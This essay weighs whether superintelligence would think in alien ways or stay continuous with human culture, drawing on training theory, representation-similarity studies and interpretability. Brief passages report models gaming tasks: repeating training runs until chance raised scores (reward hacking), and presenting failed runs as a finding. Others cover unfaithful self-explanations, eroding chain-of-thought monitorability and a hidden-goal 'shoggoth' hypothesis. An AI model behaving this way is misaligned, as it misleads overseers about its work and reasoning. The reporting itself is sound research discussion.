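# Whether superintelligence would be alien or continuous with human culture

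## What "alien" and "legible" mean when said of AI

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass every person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" in his 2014 book of that title. People who expect such systems disagree about how they would think. Those who hold the continuity view expect advanced AI to keep using and adding to concepts that humans share or can learn, because it learns from human text, works among people and builds on human knowledge. Those who hold the alien-mind view expect it to think or want in ways that human concepts do not capture.

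People who can follow a machine's reasoning can check it and learn from it; otherwise they must take its results on trust or do without them. Writers often confuse the argument by using "alien" for several different properties, some of which are no obstacle to understanding.

### Two older pictures

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out an early form of the continuity view in *The Universal Robot* (1991). Moravec argued that humans have two kinds of heredity, one through DNA and the other through culture, which passes from mind to mind by example, language and books. In this view, culture already holds far more information than the genes do, and it could carry on without human bodies once robots were fully intelligent. Moravec therefore called such machines "the children of our minds" and expected them to learn human skills and share human goals. But Moravec also describes humans listening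 as these descendants explain ever more spectacular discoveries in "baby-talk", which implies that machines' descent from human culture does not guarantee that humans will keep up with them.

The alien-mind view owes much to a diagram in a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reproduced on the site Read the Sequences. A sphere stands for all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot inside it, since members of one sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from each other. The dot is surrounded by a region of smarter minds that would still be people in some sense, then by a region of whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains every other possible mind. The idea of such a space dates back at least to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, which is the starting point for *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014). Yampolskiy treats every mind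 as a piece of software, which makes the number of possible minds infinite.

The diagram is a good warning against generalising. A claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one, as Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* puts it, and the answer to most questions about "AI" depends on the exact design. But the diagram does not show how likely each kind of mind is. A commenter under MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of *The Design Space of Minds in General* asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that human civilisation could invent in the near term. Engineers do not draw minds at random from the sphere, since the minds they produce depend on how they build them.

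### How developers make current systems

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, writes that AI "is grown more than designed". He means that developers repeat one simple adjustment an enormous number of times until a complicated system results. The system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers show the network the beginning of a document written by people and adjust the numbers so that it predicts the continuation better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explains why this simple task produces abilities. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some method of multiplication. To continue a story about a woman who wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job he also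 wants, it needs some account of what both of them want. A pretrained model can therefore simulate many personas, meaning characters with traits and aims. In later training, developers reinforce the replies they like, so that the model reliably plays one helpful persona.

Reinforcement learning on results instead rewards a model for reaching a correct or desired outcome, however it got there. In an example from Moravec's essay, a kitchen robot can chop beef with either hand, and each option has a number for how desirable it is. Whenever the robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet, the number for the hand it was using falls. After enough collisions it switches to the other hand, without anyone having shown it how. A language model might be given a mathematics problem. If its final answer is right, training makes the steps that led to it more likely next time.

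Those steps are usually text, called a chain of thought, which the model writes while working towards an answer. At present, much of a model's ability depends on it. OpenAI has tried to reward outcomes without grading the chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less to see how a model reasons.

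Much of the dispute depends on the difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning on results. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, while reinforcement learning on results rewards whatever works, which may or may not resemble the way a person would do it.

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that stands for some feature of the input or the task. At each step the network's state is a long list of numbers, and directions in that space of numbers can carry meaning. In a famous early example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave something close to the list for "queen". Researchers can also alter these patterns to change a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns that control a model's character traits, and other researchers have found a direction whose removal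 makes a model refuse far fewer requests.

### Five senses of "alien"

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful breakdown of what "alien" means. It separates alien capabilities, alien goals, ideas that humans were unlikely to have, and concepts that humans lack. "Alien" can also mean that an AI's internal process is unfamiliar, a sense the paper partly includes under capabilities.

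The kind of alienness easiest to observe is an uneven profile of abilities. Moravec noted in 1991 that desk-sized computers played chess at grandmaster level while robots could barely find and move the pieces. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use "strange intelligence" to mean a mind that combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns people do not expect. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are vastly many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them, they argue that any single score is arbitrary and that equally plausible formulas would give different ones. Pachocki agrees that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and concludes that an AI could be very useful or very dangerous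 if it beat people at enough things, even if it did not beat them at everything.

The writer Venkatesh Rao takes the objection to single scales further. Looking thirty moves ahead in a game is clearly better than looking two ahead, but in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* Rao denies that this can be extended to a general "super" intelligence, since by that measure a printed bus timetable would think a thousand moves ahead. The objection is fair against arguments that extrapolate along one measure, but weaker against a definition that counts tasks, like the one used here. Chilson and Schwitzgebel challenge that definition more directly by predicting that humans will keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. They don't show why a different architecture must be worse at something, and it might not be.

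The lack of a common scale for comparing skills does not prevent understanding. Nobody can say whether a surgeon is more skilled than a violinist, but the two can still explain their work to each other.

An AI's goals can be alien even when the thinking behind them is ordinary. The standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, an aim that almost nobody shares but anybody can understand. A stronger version of the idea is called the shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, traces the joke to December 2022, when someone drew a language model as a shoggoth holding up a small smiling mask. Marks and colleagues treat it as a serious hypothesis, in which the underlying model has its own goals and acts out the friendly persona for inscrutable reasons. They contrast this with a view of the model as a simulation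 engine with no goals beyond simulating the persona faithfully, and they leave open which is closer to the truth.

An idea may also be alien only in the sense that nobody was likely to think of it. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a system to search for ideas of this kind. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a method of evaluation. One model then scored how plausibly a set of blocks could appear together in a paper (coherence), and another scored how near the set lay to the past work of any community of authors (availability). With both put on a standard scale, they ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three by

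F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

where unavailability is availability with its sign reversed, and β, which they set at 0.7, controls how far the search strays from what researchers already do. In a separate test they built everything from data before 2025 and asked whether the scores could pick out combinations from papers of 2025. They could, at 35.9 times the chance rate, though for strictly novel combinations the best figure was 3.24 times. Human researchers wrote those papers. An idea that is alien in this sense is out of reach for a particular community at a particular date, and once someone states it, other people can use it.

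Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. A new combination of familiar parts, such as a mermaid, does not qualify. For contrast, they imagine a pattern inside a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception that changes how a rule is read, and a late branch that alters what a program returns. A person might call all of these "overturned expectations", but the model might group them by a more exact relation for which nobody has a word.

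The example is hypothetical, as are the others Pierucci and colleagues give. They argue that the lack of confirmed cases proves little, since most methods start from a human label and look for a matching pattern. That is a reason to look harder, but it isn't evidence that such representations exist. The word "adequately" also lets the boundary shift as people develop new concepts. People in 1700 had no concept of entropy, which students now learn in a term. Pierucci and colleagues hope that unfamiliar representations can be partly translated and, where possible, eventually understood, and they don't declare them permanently unknowable. If people came to understand a xeno-representation, it would become part of human knowledge, as the continuity view predicts. Whether some concepts must always stay out of reach is a further, mostly philosophical question.

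The remaining sense concerns process. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. An intelligence can be one without the other. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot that thinks and acts as a human, "however inhuman it may be in physical or mental detail". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* opens with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski similarly comparing ChatGPT to a space alien that could talk "in an eerily human way".

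A change to a picture too slight for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the data that people do not see. The classifiers had a method that differed from ours, though critics had taken their errors as proof that they had learned nothing real. People cannot read one another's neurons either, and they get along by attending to what others say and do. An unfamiliar process becomes a problem when words and actions stop being a good guide to it.

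### Three things that can be legible

Something is legible if a competent person can understand it with reasonable effort. With AI, the term can apply to a result, the reasoning that led to it, or the mechanism inside the model.

Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen. The move is the result, and anyone who knows the rules can follow it and see that it wins. A grandmaster might justify the move by saying that it drags the enemy king into the open, where the rooks can reach it. The program's computation is different from both the move and the grandmaster's justification. In a modern engine, it passes through a neural network whose numbers include no entry for "exposed king".

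Any of these can be legible without the others. Computers have solved every chess endgame with up to seven pieces by exhaustive search, and some of the wins take hundreds of moves that no grandmaster can explain. The moves are plain and certainly correct, but the justification is missing. A student can read the code of an old-fashioned chess program in an afternoon (count the pieces, try every reply to a fixed depth, keep the best line), but the program chooses each move by comparing millions of positions, which is hardly a reason a player could use. The grandmaster's explanation of the queen sacrifice may be clear and true of the position without describing anything that happened inside the engine.

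For a language model, the corresponding items are the answer, the chain of thought and the activity of the network. A readable chain of thought is more text from the same model, so we need separate evidence to tell whether it matches what the network is doing. The network's activity can also be more or less legible. Researchers may be able to locate a pattern, switch it on and off, and predict the effect without knowing what the pattern means. Pierucci and colleagues insist on distinguishing this ability from understanding the pattern, since the ability alone may be enough for some kinds of control.

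### Fast and slow takeoff

The pace of progress also matters, because understanding takes time. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. The usual argument for a fast takeoff relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Good concluded in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Pachocki now writes of a strong expectation, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

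An imaginary company called UberTool shows what a sudden version might look like. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson described a firm whose costs would fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would have to do something on the order of the invention of animal or human brains.

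### What each view has to show

An alien process could produce AI that sounds human, so defenders of continuity need evidence of more than outward familiarity. They need to show that the concepts a model uses internally are ones people have or can learn, and that this stays true as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning on results. They also need superhuman discoveries to come in a form people can learn from, and slowly enough for people to keep up. A proof that people trusted but couldn't understand would only partly support their case.

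Defenders of the alien-mind view have to show that the training people actually use leads away from human ways of thinking, and that the resulting ideas are hard to teach to people as well as surprising to experts. The size of the space of possible minds is not enough to show this, nor is a silly mistake by a brilliant system. Both sides also need a separate argument about goals, because an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could still plan in terms that any factory manager would understand.

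## What training on human text puts into a model

The continuity view depends heavily on pretraining, because that is when a model takes in what people have written. But there are several kinds of imitation, and the details of the training task determine which a model learns.

### Predicting the next word

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text begins "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. With a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 6.6 bits. Gradient descent then shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the process repeats on more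 text. The loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, not on whether the sentence is true or well argued.

Let p(x) be the probability that a human writer continues a given passage with token x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is then

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The entropy of the human text, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the unpredictability that would remain for a reader who knew the true probabilities. The divergence between the text and the model, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], is the extra loss from the model's errors in those probabilities. Training doesn't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

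The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. This follows from ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for t gives −D = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0, since the model's probabilities sum to at most 1 over the tokens that people use.

Suppose 60% of writers continue "I would like a cup of" with "tea" and 40% with "coffee". The entropy of the next word is 0.97 bits. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 90% and "coffee" 10% has an average loss of 1.42 bits, of which 0.45 is divergence from the writers' distribution. The model already favours the likelier word, but matching the 60–40 split would lower its loss. The best possible model therefore reproduces the distribution of human writing, including its mistakes. If one writer in ten misspells a word in a certain context, the best model gives the misspelling a probability of 10%.

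This result concerns only a model's output. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them in unrelated ways.

### Whether data matters more than architecture

Many people who expect continuity think that data shapes a mind more than its architecture does. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made an early case for this in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. Cannell regards the brain as a general-purpose learner that gets most of its content from experience. On Cannell's account, pretraining is a form of distillation, which means training a new network on an older one's output so that it picks up the older one's abilities. The older networks in this case are human brains. Cannell does not conclude that the resulting AI would be safe, since people are capable of harming one another.

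In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri imagines an AI with the equivalent of a human childhood, including a loving family and other children to play with. He expects most people who work on AI safety to predict that even this AI would have an alien mind. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the transistors, learning algorithm or network design. He points out that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a chat model will write about it than studying the network's weights.

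Viteri also gives reasons to think AI might be alien. Models fresh from pretraining seem rather alien to him. Computers are faster than brains at a growing range of tasks, and brain cells have to learn in a largely decentralised way, while artificial networks don't have to. He responds that only a small share of possible minds work well, so very different starting points may lead to similar results. For example, the most capable AIs share nearly the same architecture, and accurate image classifiers tend to develop detectors for the same features, such as curves.

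This is a separate argument. If AI resembles us because it learned from human text, an AI that learned from something else could turn out very different, whereas if all competent minds converge, the text hardly matters. The shared architecture is also weak evidence of convergence, because engineers copy designs that succeed. Viteri also draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. Viteri takes this to mean that brains and networks are both general learners, best described by their computing power and their data. But Sutton's examples include chess and Go programs that improved when their designers relied less on human expertise, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will stay close to human thought.

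Critics of the data argument imagine a machine with unlimited computing power that simulates every possible universe, discards those that do not match the text so far, and predicts the next word from the ones that remain. It would have the same data as a language model and the same aim of predicting well, but nothing in a human head works that way, so the same data and aim do not guarantee the same thinking. Real networks have limited computing power, and Cannell believes that physical limits push brains and networks towards the same solutions. To test this, researchers have to compare the representations inside brains and networks.

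Language only expresses thought, and most thoughts are never written down. This is another common objection, but a model might still learn a lot about thought from text. Photographs leave out most of a scene, and a network can still learn a good deal about three-dimensional space from enough of them. People also learn much of what they know about other minds from what others say. The objection is stronger for skills that people seldom put into words, such as keeping one's balance, because text may contain too little about them for a model to learn from.

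### Models as cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the view that a large model is an intelligent agent, whether alien or familiar. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies.

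Farrell and colleagues compare large models with markets. A price sums up a huge number of facts about what people want and what things cost to make, and buyers can act on it without knowing any of those facts. The summary is lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the details from it. Large models, in their view, are lossy summaries of culture that can also rearrange what they summarise, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor. They suggest that models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see.

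This account supports the idea that a superintelligence would be made from human culture more than the idea that people would understand it. A system made entirely from human contributions can still produce results that people find hard to follow. Every price comes from human choices, but no trader has the whole calculation in mind. Farrell and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the growing instability in housing.

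Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. The loss gives a reason to expect this, because a passage that seldom occurs adds little to the average and one that never occurs adds nothing. A test with video games gives some idea of how far this limitation goes. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game people have written about for nearly a decade, and its 2026 sequel (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs of the original and 35% of its runs of the sequel. The sequel is easier at that setting, and the best human players win about 95% of their runs, compared with about 85% in the original. Still, the model's performance did not collapse on a game that its training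 text covered much less, although the sequel has a lot in common with the original.

The claim that large models aren't agents has held up less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote that models "simply sample and generate text and images", while people act on a changing world and revise their beliefs about it. By late 2026, developers were giving models computers and research budgets, and the models were planning and running experiments and adjusting their plans, though often badly.

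### When predicting is harder than writing

In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's language models), Yudkowsky draws a very different conclusion from the same training task. He argues that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person writing the page can easily multiply 89 by 97 and type "8,633, 89, 97", but a model that processes the text from left to right reads 8,633 first and has to find the factors itself.

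The reduction in loss shows how much a model gains from factoring a product. Suppose an author picks two different two-digit primes at random and writes their product, followed by the primes in random order. There are 21 such primes, so a model that has learned the format but doesn't use the product will give each a probability of 1/21, for a loss of 4.4 bits on the first factor. A model that can factor 8,633 will divide its probability equally between 89 and 97, for a loss of 1 bit. That bit is entropy, because the order is random. The other 3.4 bits are divergence, which a model can eliminate by learning to factor. It could also memorise all 210 products, but this would be impossible with primes hundreds of digits long, for which factoring takes vastly more computation than multiplying.

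Yudkowsky argued that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. He did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, but he gave more ordinary examples. Scientists write a results section after seeing what happened in their experiment, while a model would have to foresee the results to predict the text. Writers may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

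An actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make can imitate them without being prone to them herself. Similarly, a model that writes like a mediocre student may be capable of better work.

Several readers accepted this argument about ability but objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion that, because the task is different from being a human and harder, it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do. One commenter replied that his title describes what the models are, while his argument concerns only what developers train them to do. Others noted that performance at chess and at calculating the digits of pi isn't limited to human level either. The brain arguably has an endless prediction task too, anticipating the signals from its eyes, and nobody has come close to predicting those perfectly. We can infer little from the difficulty of a perfect score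 about how well a learner will do or what methods it will use.

The factoring example leaves the same question open. A model could find the factors of 8,633 by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, as a schoolchild might, or by a method that no mathematician has seen. If both methods work, they have the same loss. So the example gives a good reason to think that prediction can lead to superhuman ability, but almost no information about whether that ability would be alien.

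Yudkowsky also argues that a model could predict human text without thinking like a human, just as a person can predict how a piece of flint will break without becoming like flint. That may be true of some of what a model has to learn. To predict a slip of the tongue, for example, it might use facts about the speaker that the speaker never thinks about. But much of the text consists of people reasoning step by step, as in the multiplication example from Marks and colleagues, and the easiest way to predict the next line there is probably to take the same step. I expect pretraining to produce a mixture of humanlike and non-humanlike thinking.

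### Whether imitation has a human ceiling

A model may perform better than the people it copies, even though its loss rewards only imitation. A model that has learned the games of weak chess players perfectly will play exactly as weakly as they do if it picks moves at random according to its probabilities, but its users can have it pick moves in another way.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, while 20% make each of three different blunders. A setting called temperature, T, raises the model's probability for each move to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the model finds the good move 40% of the time, like the players. At T = 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as T approaches zero. This happens because the players' mistakes are split among different moves, so the good move is the most common single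 choice.

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven advisers, the figure is about 92%. But if the advisers all learned from the same textbook and make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. Similarly, if a model's most likely answer is a common human error, sampling at a low temperature makes the model give that answer almost every time.

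In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can outperform the people whose data it was trained on. They trained models on online chess games between players below a set rating. At low temperature, the models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in this way, which the researchers linked to a lack of diversity in its data.

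In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Natalie Abreu and colleagues distinguished this cancelling of errors from two other ways a model can outdo its sources. It can learn which source to follow on each subject, so that it answers medical questions like a doctor and tax questions like an accountant. It can also combine knowledge that no single source has in full, as when it discusses in Catalan a subject that only English speakers have written about.

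So imitation doesn't strictly limit a model to the level of the best individual, but these ways of exceeding that level stay close to human thought. The move that wins the vote is one that human players chose, and a doctor could check the medical answer. A model could surpass any person's knowledge by far this way while its individual answers remained fairly easy for people to understand.

### How far current models go beyond existing ideas

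*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

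An earlier round, in October, had 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, each of six models received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch graded the work against a list of requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that a score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

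These tasks are realistic, but they are few and come from a single organisation with its own idea of good work. Reusing ideas is also normal in research, so the finding would mean more if Epoch had measured how often its human staff do it.

Another Epoch test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), measures originality more directly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Only Sol made any real improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of the recent paper's gains, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at similar running times.

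The comparison is harsh because the researchers chose a technique they already knew worked. Most human experts with the same budget might also have failed to match it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training fell short too, which suggests that carrying out the ideas was part of the difficulty.

These experiments also can't isolate the effect of human text, because the models had gone through later stages of training. Both Fable 5 and Sol repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure. A model could have learned to do this from reading about human scientists or from being rewarded for high scores.

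## Whether the concepts inside models match human concepts

If brains and networks tend towards the same solutions, as Cannell believes, their representations should resemble each other. Researchers test this by comparing the relations within each system, such as whether both treat a cat as more like a dog than like a bus. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one network may describe a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and even networks of the same size use their numbers differently.

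### Measuring similarity

Suppose researchers give two systems the same n items. For each item i, they find the k other items whose representations lie closest to it in the first system (the set Aᵢ) and in the second (the set Bᵢ). The overlap of nearest neighbours is

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k,

where |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| is the number of neighbours that the two sets share. It is 1 if the systems always agree and 0 if they never do.

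Suppose two systems represent the same six objects (cat, dog, wolf, car, bus and train) and k is 2, so each object has two nearest neighbours. In the first system, each animal's neighbours are the other two animals, and each vehicle's neighbours are the other two vehicles. The second system differs only in placing dogs near cars, so the dog's neighbours are the cat and the car, and the car's neighbours are the bus and the dog. The dog and the car each keep one of their two neighbours across the systems and score 1/2, while the other four objects keep both and score 2/2. The overlap is the average score, 5/6, or about 0.83.

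Two unrelated systems would have an average overlap of k/(n − 1), which here is 0.4, and they could reach 0.83 by luck. There are only ten ways to divide six objects into two groups of three, so a random shuffle of the second system's labels has a one in ten chance of putting the animals back together and scoring 0.83 again. Six objects are too few to rule out luck. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, the average for unrelated systems is only about 0.01.

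### Whether models agree with one another

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a single model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. They gave photographs to image models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as most similar. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image models more closely. The best overlap was about 0.16, which is sixteen times the chance level but means that the models shared fewer than two in ten of their most similar items.

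Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models. They identified two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width, the number of values in each representation. Many similarity measures use all the distances between items, near and far, and even unrelated networks score above zero on them. This chance score grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items compared, and d/n reached 8 in these experiments.

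The other is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the best match between deeper networks is more likely to score high by chance. In theory, chance can raise the best of M scores by at most an amount proportional to √(log M). Going from 144 comparisons to 2,304 raises that limit by about a quarter.

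To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is then

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.14. In the example with six objects, τ would be 0.83 and the calibrated score would be zero.

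After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. On one widely used measure that compares all the distances between items, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models matched more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and found the same pattern between language models and the larger video models they tested.

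Similarly, an underground map shows which stations are next to each other but distorts the distances, and passengers still find their way with it. So agreement about neighbours could be enough for two systems to share many categories. However, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures also differ in what they compare, so it isn't certain that the contrast is between local and overall structure.

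### Why that doesn't settle whether they agree with people

Models may resemble one another because they share much of their training data and have nearly the same architecture. They may also share features that people lack. For example, Ilyas and colleagues studied image features that people do not see. Separately trained classifiers tend to learn the same ones, which helps explain why a doctored picture that fools one classifier often fools others. Pierucci and colleagues note more generally that two systems could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description.

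A similarity score also doesn't show what a representation stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to an old philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. A pattern that becomes active for photographs of cows might stand for cows, for the green fields behind them, or for either one. Two networks trained only on photographs of cows in fields might score as perfectly similar, yet both fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

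One way to compare models' concepts with people's is to ask both which of three objects is the odd one out. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such choices from a language model and a model that also handles images, covering 1,854 everyday objects, and compared them with a similarly large set of human choices. They summarised the models' choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could easily name, such as being an animal or food. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

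This is good evidence that models can reproduce the way people sort ordinary things, but weaker evidence about how they do it, because the dimensions came from the models' choices, and a model could learn from text which objects people consider similar. When Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) took image networks' choices directly from their internal representations, agreement with people depended on the training data and objective, while size and architecture made almost no difference.

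Reading times provide another comparison between models and people. People slow down at words they do not expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by a language model's loss on it. In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. But in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that the larger models in several families predicted text better and reading times worse. The larger models underestimated how long people would spend on names, probably because even rare names appeared many times in their training data. In a second study, Oh and Schuler found that the match with people peaked after about two billion tokens of training, far fewer than the 300 billion used for GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

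The models in those studies differed from people partly because they knew more. A historian who reads an obscure king's name without pausing also differs from the average reader, but people wouldn't call the historian alien for knowing the name.

Studies using brain recordings conflict on whether larger or more accurate models match the brain better. Richard Antonello and colleagues (2023) scanned three people while they listened to stories, then predicted their brain activity from the representations inside language models. The predictions became about 15% more accurate as the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In vision, Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found the opposite trend. As image networks approached and then passed human accuracy on a standard test, they became worse at predicting activity in a part of the brain that recognises objects. Gröger and colleagues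 note that high-dimensional representations can inflate fits to brain data, as well as measures of similarity between models, so the rising trend in language models needs some caution.

Models do not consistently become more or less similar to humans as they become more capable. Similarity has risen for brain responses to stories, stayed flat for odd-one-out choices, peaked and then fallen for reading times, and fallen for one visual area of the brain. All of these studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so these trends should not be assumed to continue. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, also call the evidence mixed on whether language models replicate human thinking step by step. They add that models seem to combine text with images and other kinds of input differently from people.

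### How a language model adds two numbers

Similarity scores compare what two systems represent, but systems that represent the same things could still compute with them differently. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, answers "36 + 59". They replaced parts of the network with simpler components that were easier to interpret, and traced how these components influenced one another.

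To add 36 and 59, children learn to start with the units. Six and nine make 15, so they write down 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 gives 9 for the tens. The model instead did two kinds of work in parallel. Some components estimated the rough size of the answer from the rough sizes of the two numbers. Others worked like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither result was enough by itself, but if the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

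When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it generated an explanation about carrying the 1, which did not reflect its actual computation. It had presumably learned to explain addition from the explanations people write, and to add by whatever method predicted the right digits.

This way of adding numbers is inwardly unfamiliar by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, although the result is familiar. It uses the size of a number and its last digit, and a ten-year-old could learn it in a few minutes. Discovering it was much harder. Even for a short sum, it took a team of specialists with purpose-built tools.

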